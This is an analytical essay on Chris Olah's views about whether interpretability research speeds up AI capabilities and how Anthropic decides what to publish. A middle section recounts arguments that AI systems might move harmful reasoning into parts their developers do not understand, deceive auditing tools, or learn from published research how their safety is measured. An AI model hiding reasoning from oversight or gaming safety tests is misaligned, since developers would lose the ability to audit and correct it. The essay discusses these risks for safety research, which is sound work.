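# Chris Olah on whether interpretability research speeds up AI capabilities, and what to publish

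## How understanding a model could make models more capable

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's weights and activations to work out what computation the network performs. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the activations are the values the network's neurons take as it processes a particular input. Many researchers do this work for safety, because understanding a network might let them find faults in it before anyone relies on it. But the same knowledge might help engineers build stronger networks. Researchers call this a capability externality, an unintended gain in what AI systems can do that comes from research with another purpose. The larger worry is acceleration, the arrival of more capable AI sooner than it would otherwise have come.

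Chris Olah, one of the best-known interpretability researchers, has acknowledged since at least 2019 that understanding models could help make them more capable, and he has continued the work. He spent four years at Google Brain, then led OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team, until December 2020. He went on to co-found Anthropic, which he describes as "an AI lab focused on the safety of large models", and in June 2026 Fortune (2026) still listed him as its interpretability research lead. He also co-founded *Distill*, an online journal for clear and heavily illustrated explanations of machine learning.

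In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah explained his approach to Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions, which nobody can follow without first knowing what the variables hold. The variables correspond to features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in a photograph or, in a language model, the fact that a text is in base64 (a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters). Olah usually used "feature" to mean a single neuron, though he allowed that some features are spread across several. By then he and his colleagues understood a few small pieces of networks well enough to blank out the weights and write them back in by hand. The largest piece they had carefully understood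 contained about 50,000 parameters, at a time when the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

### Understanding a model and understanding a design

Olah's most detailed public remarks on how understanding models might speed up capabilities are comments under a forum post. The post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, is by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher posting as evhub (2019). Hubinger wrote up Olah's opinions after much discussion with him and warned readers that the text was his own interpretation. Olah called it "a pretty accurate description of my present views" and answered questions in the comments. Hubinger's post covers the speed-up only briefly, and the explanation of how it might happen comes from Olah's answers.

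Hubinger had framed the matter as a contest between deliberate design, in which people build models by understanding why they work, and neural architecture search, the automated trial of many network designs. Steven Byrnes, one of the commenters, thought this conflated understanding the weights and activations of a particular trained model with understanding why a certain architecture, learning algorithm and set of hyperparameters (the settings an engineer fixes before training) is a good choice for a given job. He thought the first kind of understanding was "great for AGI safety" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), and that the second does a lot for capabilities and not much for safety.

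Olah also kept the two apart because he expected the field to learn why designs work whatever he did, since researchers with that knowledge would outcompete those who merely searched. Nobody had the same incentive to understand individual models, so that work might not happen unless people like Olah made it a priority. If Byrnes's distinction holds, almost all of Olah's research falls on the safe side of it and would do little to speed up capabilities.

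Olah accepted the distinction but not the separation. Many people, he answered, expect the understanding of trained models to drive the understanding of design.

### One or two bits per experiment

In an ordinary experiment, a machine-learning researcher changes something about a network, trains it, and checks whether its loss (a number that measures how wrong its outputs are) is higher or lower than a baseline's. Olah estimated that this gives the researcher, optimistically, one or two bits of feedback. He argued that a researcher who understood the resulting model could get "orders of magnitude more meaningful feedback about each experiment", because they could see what the change had done inside the model and perhaps where to make the next one.

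The following illustration is not Olah's own. A result that picks out one of N equally likely possibilities carries log₂ N bits. A result of "better" or "worse" therefore carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while a result graded as much better, slightly better, slightly worse or much worse carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

*Branch Specialization* (2021), by Chelsea Voss, Olah and colleagues, describes parts of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. In one layer of 480 neurons, they identified 30 as detectors of curves and related shapes. There are roughly 2¹⁵⁸ ways to choose 30 neurons out of 480, so learning which 30 they are yields about 158 bits. That figure overstates the useful information, because a neuron's exact position within a layer is mostly arbitrary and a designer could do nothing with it. A designer could use coarser information, such as how the curve neurons are divided among the layer's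 four parallel branches. All 30 are in one branch of 96 neurons, which would have a probability below one in 10²⁰ if neurons fell into branches at random. The number of curve neurons in that branch could be anything from 0 to 30, so learning it yields at most log₂ 31, or about 5 bits. Learning the same thing about twenty families of features (colour, fur, eyes and so on) could yield up to 100 bits from a training run that otherwise gave one or two.

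So the claim about orders of magnitude is plausible as arithmetic, but it is less clear how useful the extra bits are. A bit measures how far an observation narrows the possibilities. The single bit from the loss is about the quantity the researcher wants to improve, and most of the other hundred may be irrelevant to it.

Olah's example has the same weakness, as he pointed out himself. He wrote that the neurons in InceptionV1 that detect three-dimensional curvature and geometry all form together in one very specific place, so somebody who wanted a model that handles 3D curvature better might add neurons there. The published account, *Branch Specialization*, came two years later and places a group of 3D-geometry and complex-shape detectors in the smallest branch of a layer named mixed4a. Voss and her colleagues had no full catalogue of that layer, so they could not measure the clustering as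 they had for curves. They also noted that the branch processes larger patches of the image than its neighbours do, which might account for some of the effect. Newer methods broadly support the clustering. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports specialisation in the corresponding branch of all five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e.

Nobody has shown that design suggestions from interpretability research make models more capable. In Olah's hypothetical example, he and his colleagues spent a long time studying a model and came to think that extra neurons might be especially useful in one place. "Meanwhile, someone else just went ahead and randomly added a bunch of new layers", tried a dozen other changes to the architecture, and got much better results. He used this to illustrate how hard it is to outcompete the usual way of doing machine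 learning. Rich feedback on each experiment would have to be more useful than poor feedback on a great many experiments, and in 2019 it was not.

### What would make other researchers care

Olah saw a second link between understanding models and designing them, based on researchers' incentives. In 2018 he interviewed machine-learning researchers he respected at leading groups and asked what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all of them said they wanted it to give them actionable steps for improving their models. Olah concluded that interpretability "will accelerate a lot" if it can help with design, and that this is also when it helps capabilities.

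He gave no names or numbers for these interviews, so they are an informed insider's impression rather than a survey, but the conclusion does not depend on exact figures. A small field that wants more people and money will find them most easily among those who build models for a living, and these people want better models. The field's growth can therefore depend on improving capabilities even if its research is not aimed at that. Some in the field now make this connection openly. Goodfire, an interpretability company, compares its tools to those software engineers use to understand, edit and debug an application, and expects its tools to make AI systems more useful and reliable, as well as better aligned with what people want.

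### The checkerboard patterns

In 2019, Olah wrote that the best candidate so far for an example of this approach improving capabilities was *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016), an article he had published with two colleagues at Google Brain.

The article is about a flaw in images that neural networks generate. Viewed closely, many of them showed a faint checkerboard pattern, most obviously in areas of strong colour. Such networks usually start from a small, coarse image and enlarge it in stages by an operation called deconvolution, in which each point of the small image contributes to a square of pixels in the larger one. The pattern appears when the distance between neighbouring squares (the stride) does not divide their width (the kernel size) evenly, because the squares then overlap more in some places than in others. With squares three pixels wide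 set two pixels apart, some pixels along a line receive twice as many contributions as their neighbours. In two dimensions, some pixels receive four times as many as others. A network could in principle learn weights that cancel the pattern, but in practice networks struggle to do so, and using several layers of deconvolution often makes it worse.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah replaced deconvolution with two steps. They first enlarged the image by copying the nearest pixel, then applied an ordinary convolution, the standard operation by which image networks compute features. They tested this on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The images showed patterns at two scales when the last two layers used deconvolution, and at one scale when only the last layer did. When no layer used it, the patterns disappeared. The same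 replacement also removed the patterns from the output of a network that redraws photographs in the style of a painting.

The patterns appeared before any training, in the output of networks with random weights, so the three researchers concluded that the architecture caused them, not the adversarial training. They said that researchers might learn much of what makes a good generator without waiting for slow training runs, and that thinking carefully about architectures might reveal more easy improvements, even in designs that seemed to work.

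Olah thought it significant that the success had less to do with a better score on some standard test than with "getting models to do what we intend". If that were typical, interpretability would tend to produce capabilities that safety researchers want anyway. But this is only one example, and it doesn't fit his summary neatly. The 2016 article promised forthcoming Google Brain papers with state-of-the-art results from the same technique, which suggests that benchmark scores mattered too. The example is also doubtful evidence of Byrnes's first kind of understanding driving the second. The three researchers mostly reasoned about an operation and its geometry, which is knowledge of why a design works or fails, and they could see the flaw even in an untrained network. The case supports the idea that reasoning can beat blind trial much more than it supports the idea that reading a trained model's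 features will lead to better models.

In the 2021 interview, Wiblin asked Olah whether interpretability had ever helped make a system work better. Olah said it had caught things worth worrying about, but he knew of no case yet where that had led to a fix. He would like understanding networks to become an ordinary tool for improving them. He added that this would be "a bit of a double-edged sword", because he rather liked that his research generally had not made models more capable.

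### Three routes

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan distinguish three ways such research could advance capabilities.

Interpretability research might produce an insight that improves models directly, for instance if an attempt to make a network easier to interpret also made it perform better. Olah's extra curvature neurons would be an example if anyone had shown that they help. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable, although Anthropic's work on SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons easier to read, had led to almost no loss of performance. Stephen Casper, one of several researchers whose opinions they printed, thought that most techniques that make a network more interpretable also harm its performance.

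A finding about how models work might also give a capabilities researcher an idea, with no further involvement from the interpretability team. Hobbhahn and Chan gave two real examples, both papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's research on induction heads, a mechanism inside language models, was a core motivation. Vision research can prompt similar ideas. In a commentary for the vision paper *Branch Specialization*, neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes wondered whether tuning the neurons of each branch separately would improve performance.

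The remaining route is faster iteration, which comes closest to Olah's argument about bits. If engineers had a tool that reliably detected whether a network had learned a specific concept, they could adjust its training, check again, and reach the behaviour they wanted in fewer rounds. They could do this without discovering anything new about architecture.

As of 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan attributed very few capability gains to interpreting concrete networks beyond those two papers. Most advances had come from high-level ideas combined with trial and error, much as Olah had described four years before. This did not reassure them, because they thought it likely that a tool's potential for capabilities grows in proportion to its usefulness for alignment. The short list of gains might only mean that interpretability was still too far behind the state of the art to be much use for either. Lucius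 Bushnaq, another researcher they consulted, thought proper alignment would require people to understand language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. He expected anyone who could do that to have a high risk of setting off massive improvements in capability.

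## Olah's argument for accepting the risk

In his 2019 post on Olah's views, Hubinger wrote that interpretability research probably speeds up AI capabilities. He reported that Olah considered this a real downside but was willing to bet that the benefits outweigh it.

The outcome depends on whether people who understand their models can design better ones than automated search can find. If they can, interpretability will speed up capabilities, but it will also move the field towards deliberate design, which Olah expected to help alignment significantly. If they can't, that shift won't happen, but there will be little acceleration, and interpretability will still be useful for finding faults in models. In either case, any harm comes with a benefit, which Olah expected to be larger.

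This argument holds only if interpretability can't speed up AI without changing how the field designs its models. It also requires that deliberate design be safer, and that looking for faults be worth the effort even if deliberate design doesn't prevail.

### What Olah expected to gain

The first benefit Olah listed was auditing. Developers would examine a model's internals before releasing it, to check that it had learned what they intended. If it had learned something dangerous instead, they could throw it away and train another. Auditing would be useful even if nobody built a more capable model. Olah's team at OpenAI measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, perhaps so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher has to work out what changed by studying the network's internals, without looking at the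 images it gets wrong.

Olah's second argument was about deliberate design. Engineers who know why a system works should also know more about how it might fail. He also expected attitudes to change, and explained this by comparing machine learning to bridge building. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood might not realise what could go wrong with a bigger pile. Once they have seen someone analyse a bridge's structure, they will notice when nobody has done it. Similarly, if researchers normally understood part of their models, they might start to worry about the parts they didn't understand.

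That is a prediction about how people would behave, and the analogy doesn't prove it. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who joined the discussion under Hubinger's post, thought that experience in other fields supported the general idea. He argued that in nearly every branch of science and engineering, people make useful things that do what they want by understanding the parts and combining them deliberately. He said random combination only seems to work well in AI because nobody sees all the failed attempts. He concluded that better understanding is good even if it brings artificial general intelligence sooner.

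### Safety benefits first

In the comments, Olah called ordinary machine learning and neural architecture search "formidable competitors", and thought interpretability needed a lot of progress before principled design could seriously compete with them. He therefore expected interpretability to bring significant returns before it accelerated capabilities, and believed it had already brought some. He wrote that he would be "a bit more cautious about this type of argumentation" if interpretability seemed to be accelerating capabilities "on the present margin".

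This is a weak condition. Olah said he would trust the argument less, but he didn't say he would slow the research down. He also didn't say how much acceleration it would take, and the acceleration might be hard to notice, because a company that improves a model using someone else's interpretability finding doesn't have to announce it.

Safety researcher Nate Soares was more worried about the field's later progress. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he supported the research and guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if it became successful enough to matter strategically, it would produce serious capability improvements "before it saves us".

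Olah and Soares could both be right. Auditing might catch ordinary faults for years before interpretability affects capabilities. The research might then start to speed up AI well before it can make very powerful systems safe. Olah's point about timing is reassuring about the early years, but it is no reason to expect the most important safety benefits to come before the acceleration.

### Interpretability can help trial and error too

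Insights from deliberate design can also speed up automated search, though Olah's argument treats the two as rivals. If interpretability researchers explain why a certain family of architectures works, experimenters can use the explanation to drop unpromising designs and search the rest faster. They could end up with a stronger model that nobody understands, because the explanation covers only the previous one. The research would then have sped up capabilities while the field still worked by trial and error.

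In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan considered a similar case, in which a breakthrough in understanding superposition made transformers (the architecture behind most language models) more efficient and easier to interpret. Superposition is when a layer stores more features than it has neurons. They thought this breakthrough might be better than reaching the same capabilities through scale and trial and error. But they also thought other researchers would probably soon modify the new architectures by trial and error, making them harder to interpret again. The safety benefit would then fade while the efficiency gain remained.

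This seems to me the most serious gap in the 2019 argument.

It requires only making automated search more efficient, not outperforming it. Hobbhahn and Chan give two examples of papers inspired by induction heads, which show that capabilities researchers do pick up ideas from interpretability.

Olah still had a high opinion of automatic methods in 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dario Amodei* episode that year, he described a common attitude in his field, that "gradient descent is smarter than you". Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. His example was sparse networks, which are designed so that few connections or neurons are active at once. He found the approach very principled but had the impression that it hadn't worked out well. He suspected that ordinary training was already searching for sparse solutions, more efficiently than the designers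 could, and packing them into a dense network. This example concerns the search for weights, not architectures, but it fits his 2019 view that automatic processes often beat well-reasoned designs.

In the same episode, Amodei attributed much of the progress in AI to larger networks, more data and more computing power. Deliberate design therefore competes with scale as well as with automated search. But scale could also make understanding more valuable. One commenter under Soares's post relayed an argument that tinkering becomes more expensive as models grow, so researchers may turn to interpretability for ideas. An engineer who can afford only a few training runs has more reason to want detailed feedback from each.

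Some companies now hope to bring about that change. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Eric Ho of Goodfire, describes interpretability as a way to turn AI development from "witchcraft" into intentional engineering. That is close to what Olah wanted in 2019, but a company's ambition is little evidence that deliberate design is becoming the norm.

### Whether a little understanding is worse than none

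Ray Arnold, who comments as Raemon, raised a different worry under Hubinger's post. Perhaps nobody can build general intelligence with completely opaque methods, but people with a moderate understanding can. They might then build such a system without understanding enough to make it safe.

Hubinger doubted that opacity would prevent general intelligence, since evolution produced it by blind search and existing black-box methods were already powerful. He also argued that safety depends on how the possible routes to general intelligence compare, since some are shorter than others and some are easier to align. Interpretability opens up more of the alignable routes. If one of these is also the shortest, even developers who ignore safety and only want to get there fastest will take a safer route.

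But a shorter path to advanced AI also leaves less time for other safety work. Hubinger's reply works only if the new path is safer by enough to make up for the lost time, and he wrote that it was unclear how much transparency would improve the odds of alignment.

Shah thought Arnold's worry relied on too many assumptions. He argued that the direct effect of understanding AI better is to make people more likely to build systems that do what they want. Better understanding is harmful only if there is a range of understanding in which people can build capable systems but not safe ones, and the field is just below that range. Shah added that if the dangerous range always comes first, slow progress also leads to disaster. The best options would then be to race ahead and hope to skip the range, or to work in secret until safe systems were possible. He presented these conclusions as a sign that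 something was wrong with the argument.

Soares recommended in 2023 that researchers keep private any understanding that could significantly advance capabilities, so secrecy no longer looks like such an odd conclusion. Shah expected his optimistic view to be much less accurate if AI capabilities jumped suddenly instead of growing gradually.

### Seeing more without being safer

Ben Pace, another commenter, questioned whether transparency brings security at all. In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), he imagined a prison whose staff make the inmates work. The staff begin watching office block 17, where they reward good work and punish plotting. The inmates work well in block 17 and dig their tunnel in block 18. The staff can see more and get more useful work done, but the prison is no more secure.

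Pace thought something similar could happen with AI systems that work against their developers. Anyone with access to a network can already see every weight, but they may understand only some of the computation. If developers reward and punish only the parts they understand, harmful reasoning may move to the parts they don't. He extended the bridge analogy, saying a badly built AI might be like a bridge that looks for its own weaknesses and hides them until it can bring itself down.

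Shah replied that developers should try to avoid creating a powerful adversary. A tool for catching harmful tendencies early would need a very low failure rate, but it would not yet face a strong opponent trying to defeat it. This is a reasonable defence of auditing during development, but it is less reassuring about a finished model that is already deceptive. Hubinger made the same exception when describing auditing, by assuming that the model was not actively trying to deceive the tools.

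Olah has since acknowledged that models may have many places where safety problems could go unnoticed. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that current methods are like a telescope that shows only a small fraction of the stars. Some of the rest may be impossible to observe, and he said he thinks a lot about what that would mean for safety.

Daniel Filan, who later reviewed Hubinger's post, thought the strongest objection to the whole approach was that auditing might not keep up with larger models. Olah's team had by then explained parts of a network by inspecting neurons and weights by hand, and Filan did not expect that to scale. Olah was hopeful, noting that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand vision models. But he also admitted he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism", so his decision to continue is not strong evidence of how good he thought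 the odds were.

The outlook had improved by 2024. Olah told Fridman he had once thought his work might end in explaining why the problem was intractable. Instead, dictionary learning, a fairly simple method for separating a network's features, worked on a small model and then on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. This weakens Filan's objection. It also brings the research closer to the models that companies are competing to improve, although Olah had told Wiblin in 2021 why he thought working with the largest models was necessary.

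### When the same knowledge serves both purposes

Lucius Bushnaq accepted the risk for a different reason. In a 2023 public debate, *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, his opponent Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that a readable program equivalent to GPT-4 would help capabilities much more than safety. He said programmers could optimise it one module at a time, but knowing what each function did would not tell them whether it was dangerous. For example, a function that recognises guns is useful for both attack and self-defence.

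Bushnaq agreed that such knowledge would have more than one use. He said that quantum mechanics made both lasers and atomic bombs possible, and that nobody could have known about either before it. He still thought the gamble was worthwhile "to an extent", because he saw no shortcut to aligning systems much smarter than people. Engineers can get enormous new machines to work on the first try because they have solid theories, and he did not expect AI developers to do the same without a comparable understanding of neural networks.

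Olah's 2019 argument makes the risk seem small, because either acceleration comes with a safer way of working or it hardly happens. Bushnaq expected some acceleration by default, but accepted it because he thought alignment would fail without the understanding that interpretability could provide. His argument therefore still holds if interpretability helps trial and error, but it fails if there is another way to align AI, or if developers use the new knowledge to build dangerous systems before safety researchers can use it to prevent them.

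### An example with numbers

A simple formula shows how much depends on the gap in Olah's argument. The formula and its numbers are illustrative and are not Olah's.

Let S be the value of auditing, B the benefit of a move to deliberate design, and A the harm from acceleration. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate design wins | p | S + B − A |
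| Insights speed up trial and error | q | S − A |
| Little acceleration | 1 − p − q | S |

Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives an expected value of S + p(B − A) − qA.

Olah's argument in effect sets q to zero. The expected value is then positive for any p, as long as auditing is worth something and B is at least as large as A. With S = 1, B = 10, A = 6 and p = 0.2, the expected value is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8.

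If q rises and the other numbers stay the same, the expected value falls to 1.8 − 0.3 × 6 = 0 at q = 0.3 and to −1.2 at q = 0.5. At that point the research is expected to do more harm than good, even though deliberate design is as likely to win as before and would bring the same benefit.

The break-even point also depends heavily on the value of auditing. If auditing is worth 3 instead of 1, the break-even q rises to about 0.63. If Pace's worry is serious enough to make auditing worthless, it falls to about 0.13. Someone who agrees with Bushnaq that the understanding is necessary for alignment would give S a very large value and could accept a high q.

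One commenter under Soares's post would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could look inside their models and did so. The commenter preferred this to having neither the six-month advance nor the interpretability tools.

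## How Olah says his team decides what to publish

Someone who accepts the risk of doing interpretability research still has to decide how much of it to share. Anthropic could use a finding to check its own models for faults without sharing it with other companies that might use it to build stronger models. In a short comment in March 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, Olah explained how the company makes these decisions.

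Olah was answering a question about *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's statement of its strategy. A reader had taken it to mean that Anthropic withholds capabilities research and publishes the rest, and wondered whether the company should be more cautious. The reader gave two examples. Anthropic counts RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers) as safety research, but RLHF also makes models more valuable. And a Stanford group had just published Hyena, a design meant to rival the transformer, and credited interpretability research with inspiring it.

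Olah didn't think it would be responsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic considers safe to publish, but he described how it decides. "We don't consider any research area to be blanket safe to publish," he wrote. Anthropic looks at each release separately, "weighing expected safety benefit against capabilities/acceleratory risk". For difficult cases it has a formal infohazard review, an internal check on whether publishing information could do harm.

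He didn't comment on RLHF or Hyena. Since the question was about Anthropic, his "we" probably means the whole company, not only the interpretability team.

### What the comment commits Anthropic to

If no research area is automatically safe, nobody at Anthropic can skip asking whether a paper is safe to publish just because it is about interpretability. But a company could follow this rule by considering each paper briefly and then publishing all of them. Outsiders can see what Anthropic publishes but not what it withholds, so they can't tell a strict check from a lenient one. Olah gave no example of an interpretability result that Anthropic withheld, though even one would help.

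Olah didn't say who estimates the benefit and the risk that his team weighs, or what the team does when the estimates are very uncertain. He also didn't say that Anthropic publishes every result that passes. The company could hold back a result with a large safety benefit and almost no risk, perhaps for commercial reasons, without contradicting anything he wrote.

It may also be impossible to do the weighing well. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 post by Hobbhahn and Chan, one commenter doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would help alignment more than capabilities. The commenter expected this to become clear only years after publication, once the field had worked out how to use them. Commenters disagreed even about work that was already public. James Payor thought Anthropic's papers on transformer circuits were great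 but probably shouldn't have been published. Another commenter saw a potentially huge benefit, because such papers draw many researchers into useful interpretability work.

The only risk Olah mentioned was speeding up AI. Hobbhahn and Chan also considered two others. If researchers publish a good test for deception, developers might train their models against it and end up with models that pass but still deceive people in ways the test's designers hadn't thought of. Future models might also learn from published research how people measure their safety. Hobbhahn and Chan thought these risks were much less important than capability gains. Anthropic could subtract them from a paper's safety benefit, but Olah's comment doesn't make clear whether it does.

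Olah's claim about the formal review is his most concrete, since it implies a set procedure. He didn't say who takes part, whether they include anyone from outside the research team, or whether they can block a release. Who decides that a case is difficult also matters a great deal, because if the researchers do, a dangerous result whose importance they have missed will never reach the review.

Olah gave no reason for keeping the criteria private, but a list of the findings Anthropic considers most dangerous would show capabilities researchers where to look. That is a good reason to keep the criteria secret, but it doesn't apply to the procedure. Conjecture, another AI company that was worried about acceleration, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* partly to encourage accountability. The policy has three levels of disclosure. Each secret or private project must keep a list of the people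 who know about it, and a named coordinator has access to all of them. Anthropic could publish the same sort of information, or the number of results it holds back each year, without revealing the results themselves. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's account, but they could hold it to what it had published.

In four sentences from March 2023, Olah described how Anthropic decides on releases, but not what capabilities research it does or why. His comment is sometimes read as a promise about that research. In April 2023, a participant in the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post cited it to dispute the claim that Anthropic had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. Someone else replied that Olah had only said Anthropic wasn't seeking capability advances for their own sake, though he hadn't said that either. The first participant then admitted to having read too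 quickly.

### What Anthropic says it withholds

In *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish research aimed at making AI systems better at any sort of task, to avoid speeding up progress in capabilities. Such research includes work on making large language models more efficient. The company lists mechanistic interpretability under "alignment science", the study of whether AI systems are really aligned and how well alignment methods work. It gives no publication rule for that category.

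These categories depend on the aim of the research, but an interpretability project can have effects its researchers didn't intend. Suppose someone studying how transformers store features discovers a way to train them at half the cost. The project would still be alignment science by its aim, and the reader on LessWrong had assumed Anthropic publishes alignment science. Under Olah's rule, the company would have to consider what other people could do with the discovery. His comment is therefore more cautious than the reader's interpretation of *Core views*, at least as written.

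Anthropic has also held back a model. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before deploying it publicly. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. The delay is better evidence of restraint than a policy statement, because an early release could have brought in customers and investment. But the decision was about a product, and the delay lasted only about a year. Anthropic also warned that too much caution could leave safety-minded researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

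Nick Joseph, another Anthropic co-founder, later described a more open policy on a podcast. He said Anthropic publishes its safety research in as much detail as it can so that other companies can reproduce it. A critic on LessWrong doubted this, having counted only about five papers that year from a very large safety team. Olah's rule might explain the low number, but so might commercial secrecy or researchers being too busy to write up their results.

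### Four other rules

Hobbhahn and Chan asked several people in the field what they would do. One, identified only as Richard, would publish almost all mechanistic interpretability research. He thought its dangers were such a low priority that objections probably came more from a wish to follow moral rules than from an estimate of the consequences.

Others in the discussion gave more reasons to publish. Very few people work on interpretability and many work on capabilities, so a published paper may help interpretability much more. A researcher at the University of Melbourne pointed out that academics will publish regardless. Drawing them into interpretability, even the parts that also help capabilities, seemed better than having them continue with the papers they were already writing.

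Publishing nearly everything offers little protection against a rare, very harmful result. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that a small number of publishing decisions would have most of the impact, and warned that five harmless minor papers are no evidence that a major one will be harmless too. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 99 papers in 100 each do 1 unit of good and the remaining one does 200 units of harm. The average paper then does about 1 unit of harm (0.99 − 2 = −1.01), yet a team that publishes five papers has a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of publishing no harmful ones. If a reviewer could reliably pick out the one bad paper, the other 99 would be worth publishing, which is the best argument for deciding case by case.

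Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought choosing what to research mattered more than choosing what to publish. If publishing a project would do harm, he argued, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He wanted a large field that values scientific understanding, and would be sad to see one where people gain status by making models better. He accepted that some results might directly help capabilities researchers, and thought this was worth checking before publication. But he considered indirect effects too hard to track, and feared that trying to track them would paralyse people.

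Nanda's approach avoids a good deal of secrecy, but it requires researchers to predict their results before they start, which he admitted can be hard. It also leaves out the slow spread of ideas from one field to another, so if most acceleration happens that way, his rule won't account for it.

Hobbhahn and Chan proposed differential publishing, which means choosing how widely to share a result according to how much it could help capabilities compared with safety. They said a private document might go to a few trusted colleagues, while a post on LessWrong reaches more people, many of whom care about alignment. Preprints and conference papers reach a much larger audience that mostly doesn't. They thought the riskiest results to share were new insights into how networks work, and saw very little danger in reporting one more circuit of a familiar kind.

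This is the closest of the four to Olah's rule, and it gives a team a useful option between releasing a result to everyone and withholding it. Most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small group of researchers. But newcomers and people without connections can't build on documents they never see, or point out mistakes in them. It is also hard to keep the audience small, because a forum post can go viral and nobody can take back a published idea.

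Nate Soares would go further. If he had "magic coordination powers", he would create a large interpretability community whose members share research freely with each other but with no one else. They would also promise not to use it to advance capabilities until humanity understands intelligence well enough to do so wisely. Soares's proposal explicitly restricts what researchers do with their own findings, unlike the other three proposals and Olah's rule. Anthropic, which builds frontier models, keeps results that fail its review internal, and Olah didn't say whether it may use them to build its next model.

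Secrecy is difficult to put into practice. Bushnaq, who also wanted more secrecy, noted that organisations had little infrastructure for sharing research securely, and suggested starting with non-disclosure agreements, some based only on honour. A closed community would also lose the help of outsiders. One defender of openness argued that interpretability tools improve as thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes, much as cars and software libraries have.

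### A tool that explains every circuit

One participant in the 2023 discussion asked whether the others would publish or temporarily keep private a tool that could explain an entire network, circuit by circuit, in terms that are easy to understand.

The safety benefit would be enormous, because developers could check models for dangerous computations before releasing them. The risk might be as large, since Bushnaq saw a high risk of massive capability gains once people understand a language model well enough to write one by hand.

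Richard's rule gives no clear answer, since he would publish "almost all" such work and this tool is an obvious candidate for the exception. Nanda's rule points towards release. He considers a result harmful if it would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models, and this tool would help them by adding to that understanding. Soares would share the tool only with people who had promised not to use it for capabilities. Under Olah's rule it would surely go to the infohazard review, and nobody outside Anthropic could predict the result.

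Differential publishing would start with a small trusted group, but in this case it is hard to decide whom to include. The companies that train the most powerful models could do the most for safety with the tool, but they are also the best placed to use it to make their models stronger. Sharing it with outside auditors might avoid some of the problem, if the companies let the auditors examine their models and the auditors kept the tool to themselves.

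One reply in the discussion was that the example isn't very informative, because the main reason to publish interpretability research is to help the field advance, and with this tool the field would have more or less finished its work. That is true of the research, but other developers would still need the tool to check their own models. The example also shows how much a publication rule depends on how far the field has come. Someone can reasonably favour publishing nearly everything while the tools are weak and want to change the rule before the tools become strong.

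### Pressure inside a company

Olah's rule also depends on the judgement of people who work for a company that sells AI models. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised this in a comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's post. He worried that most interpretability research comes from people who haven't ruled out working on capabilities, and named Anthropic as the biggest publisher. Someone asked why he was treating the company as one unit when its interpretability team didn't seem to be aiming at capabilities. Habryka answered that an organisation's incentives usually predict behaviour better than one team's intentions do. He guessed that the team felt strong pressure to find things its colleagues in capabilities research could use.

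Another participant would be surprised if managers were setting the team's research directions with capabilities in mind. This person thought it more likely that the team had nearly full autonomy and that the company influenced it through hiring and culture.

Habryka answered that he had a subtler pressure in mind. People want to do work that excites their colleagues, and at Anthropic the most exciting work would be closely connected to improving capabilities. He didn't think this was the main pressure on the team, but he would be surprised if it wasn't substantial.

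That is plausible of almost any workplace, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence from inside the company. The pressure he described would also affect the choice of research more than the decision to publish. Once a team has a result that could improve models, a company has a commercial reason to keep it from competitors. Concern about acceleration also favours secrecy, so outsiders can learn little about the motive from the decision to withhold the result. The two incentives are more likely to conflict over whether Anthropic uses the result itself, which Olah's rule doesn't cover.

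In notes titled *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, the software researcher Andy Matuschak criticised the company's statement for not discussing anyone's incentives. He thought the founders, funders, employees and the company itself would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, so a claim that they would resist needed much more justification. He also asked whether other companies would take any notice of the safety research Anthropic published. If they ignore it, the benefit in Olah's weighing is smaller than it looks.

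Olah has since spoken publicly about these incentives, on 25 May 2026 at the Vatican's presentation of *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. In the speech, which Anthropic published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he said that every frontier AI lab, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed the need to stay commercially viable and at the frontier of research, along with geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition. However sincere the people in these labs are, he said, "we will always be influenced by those incentives".

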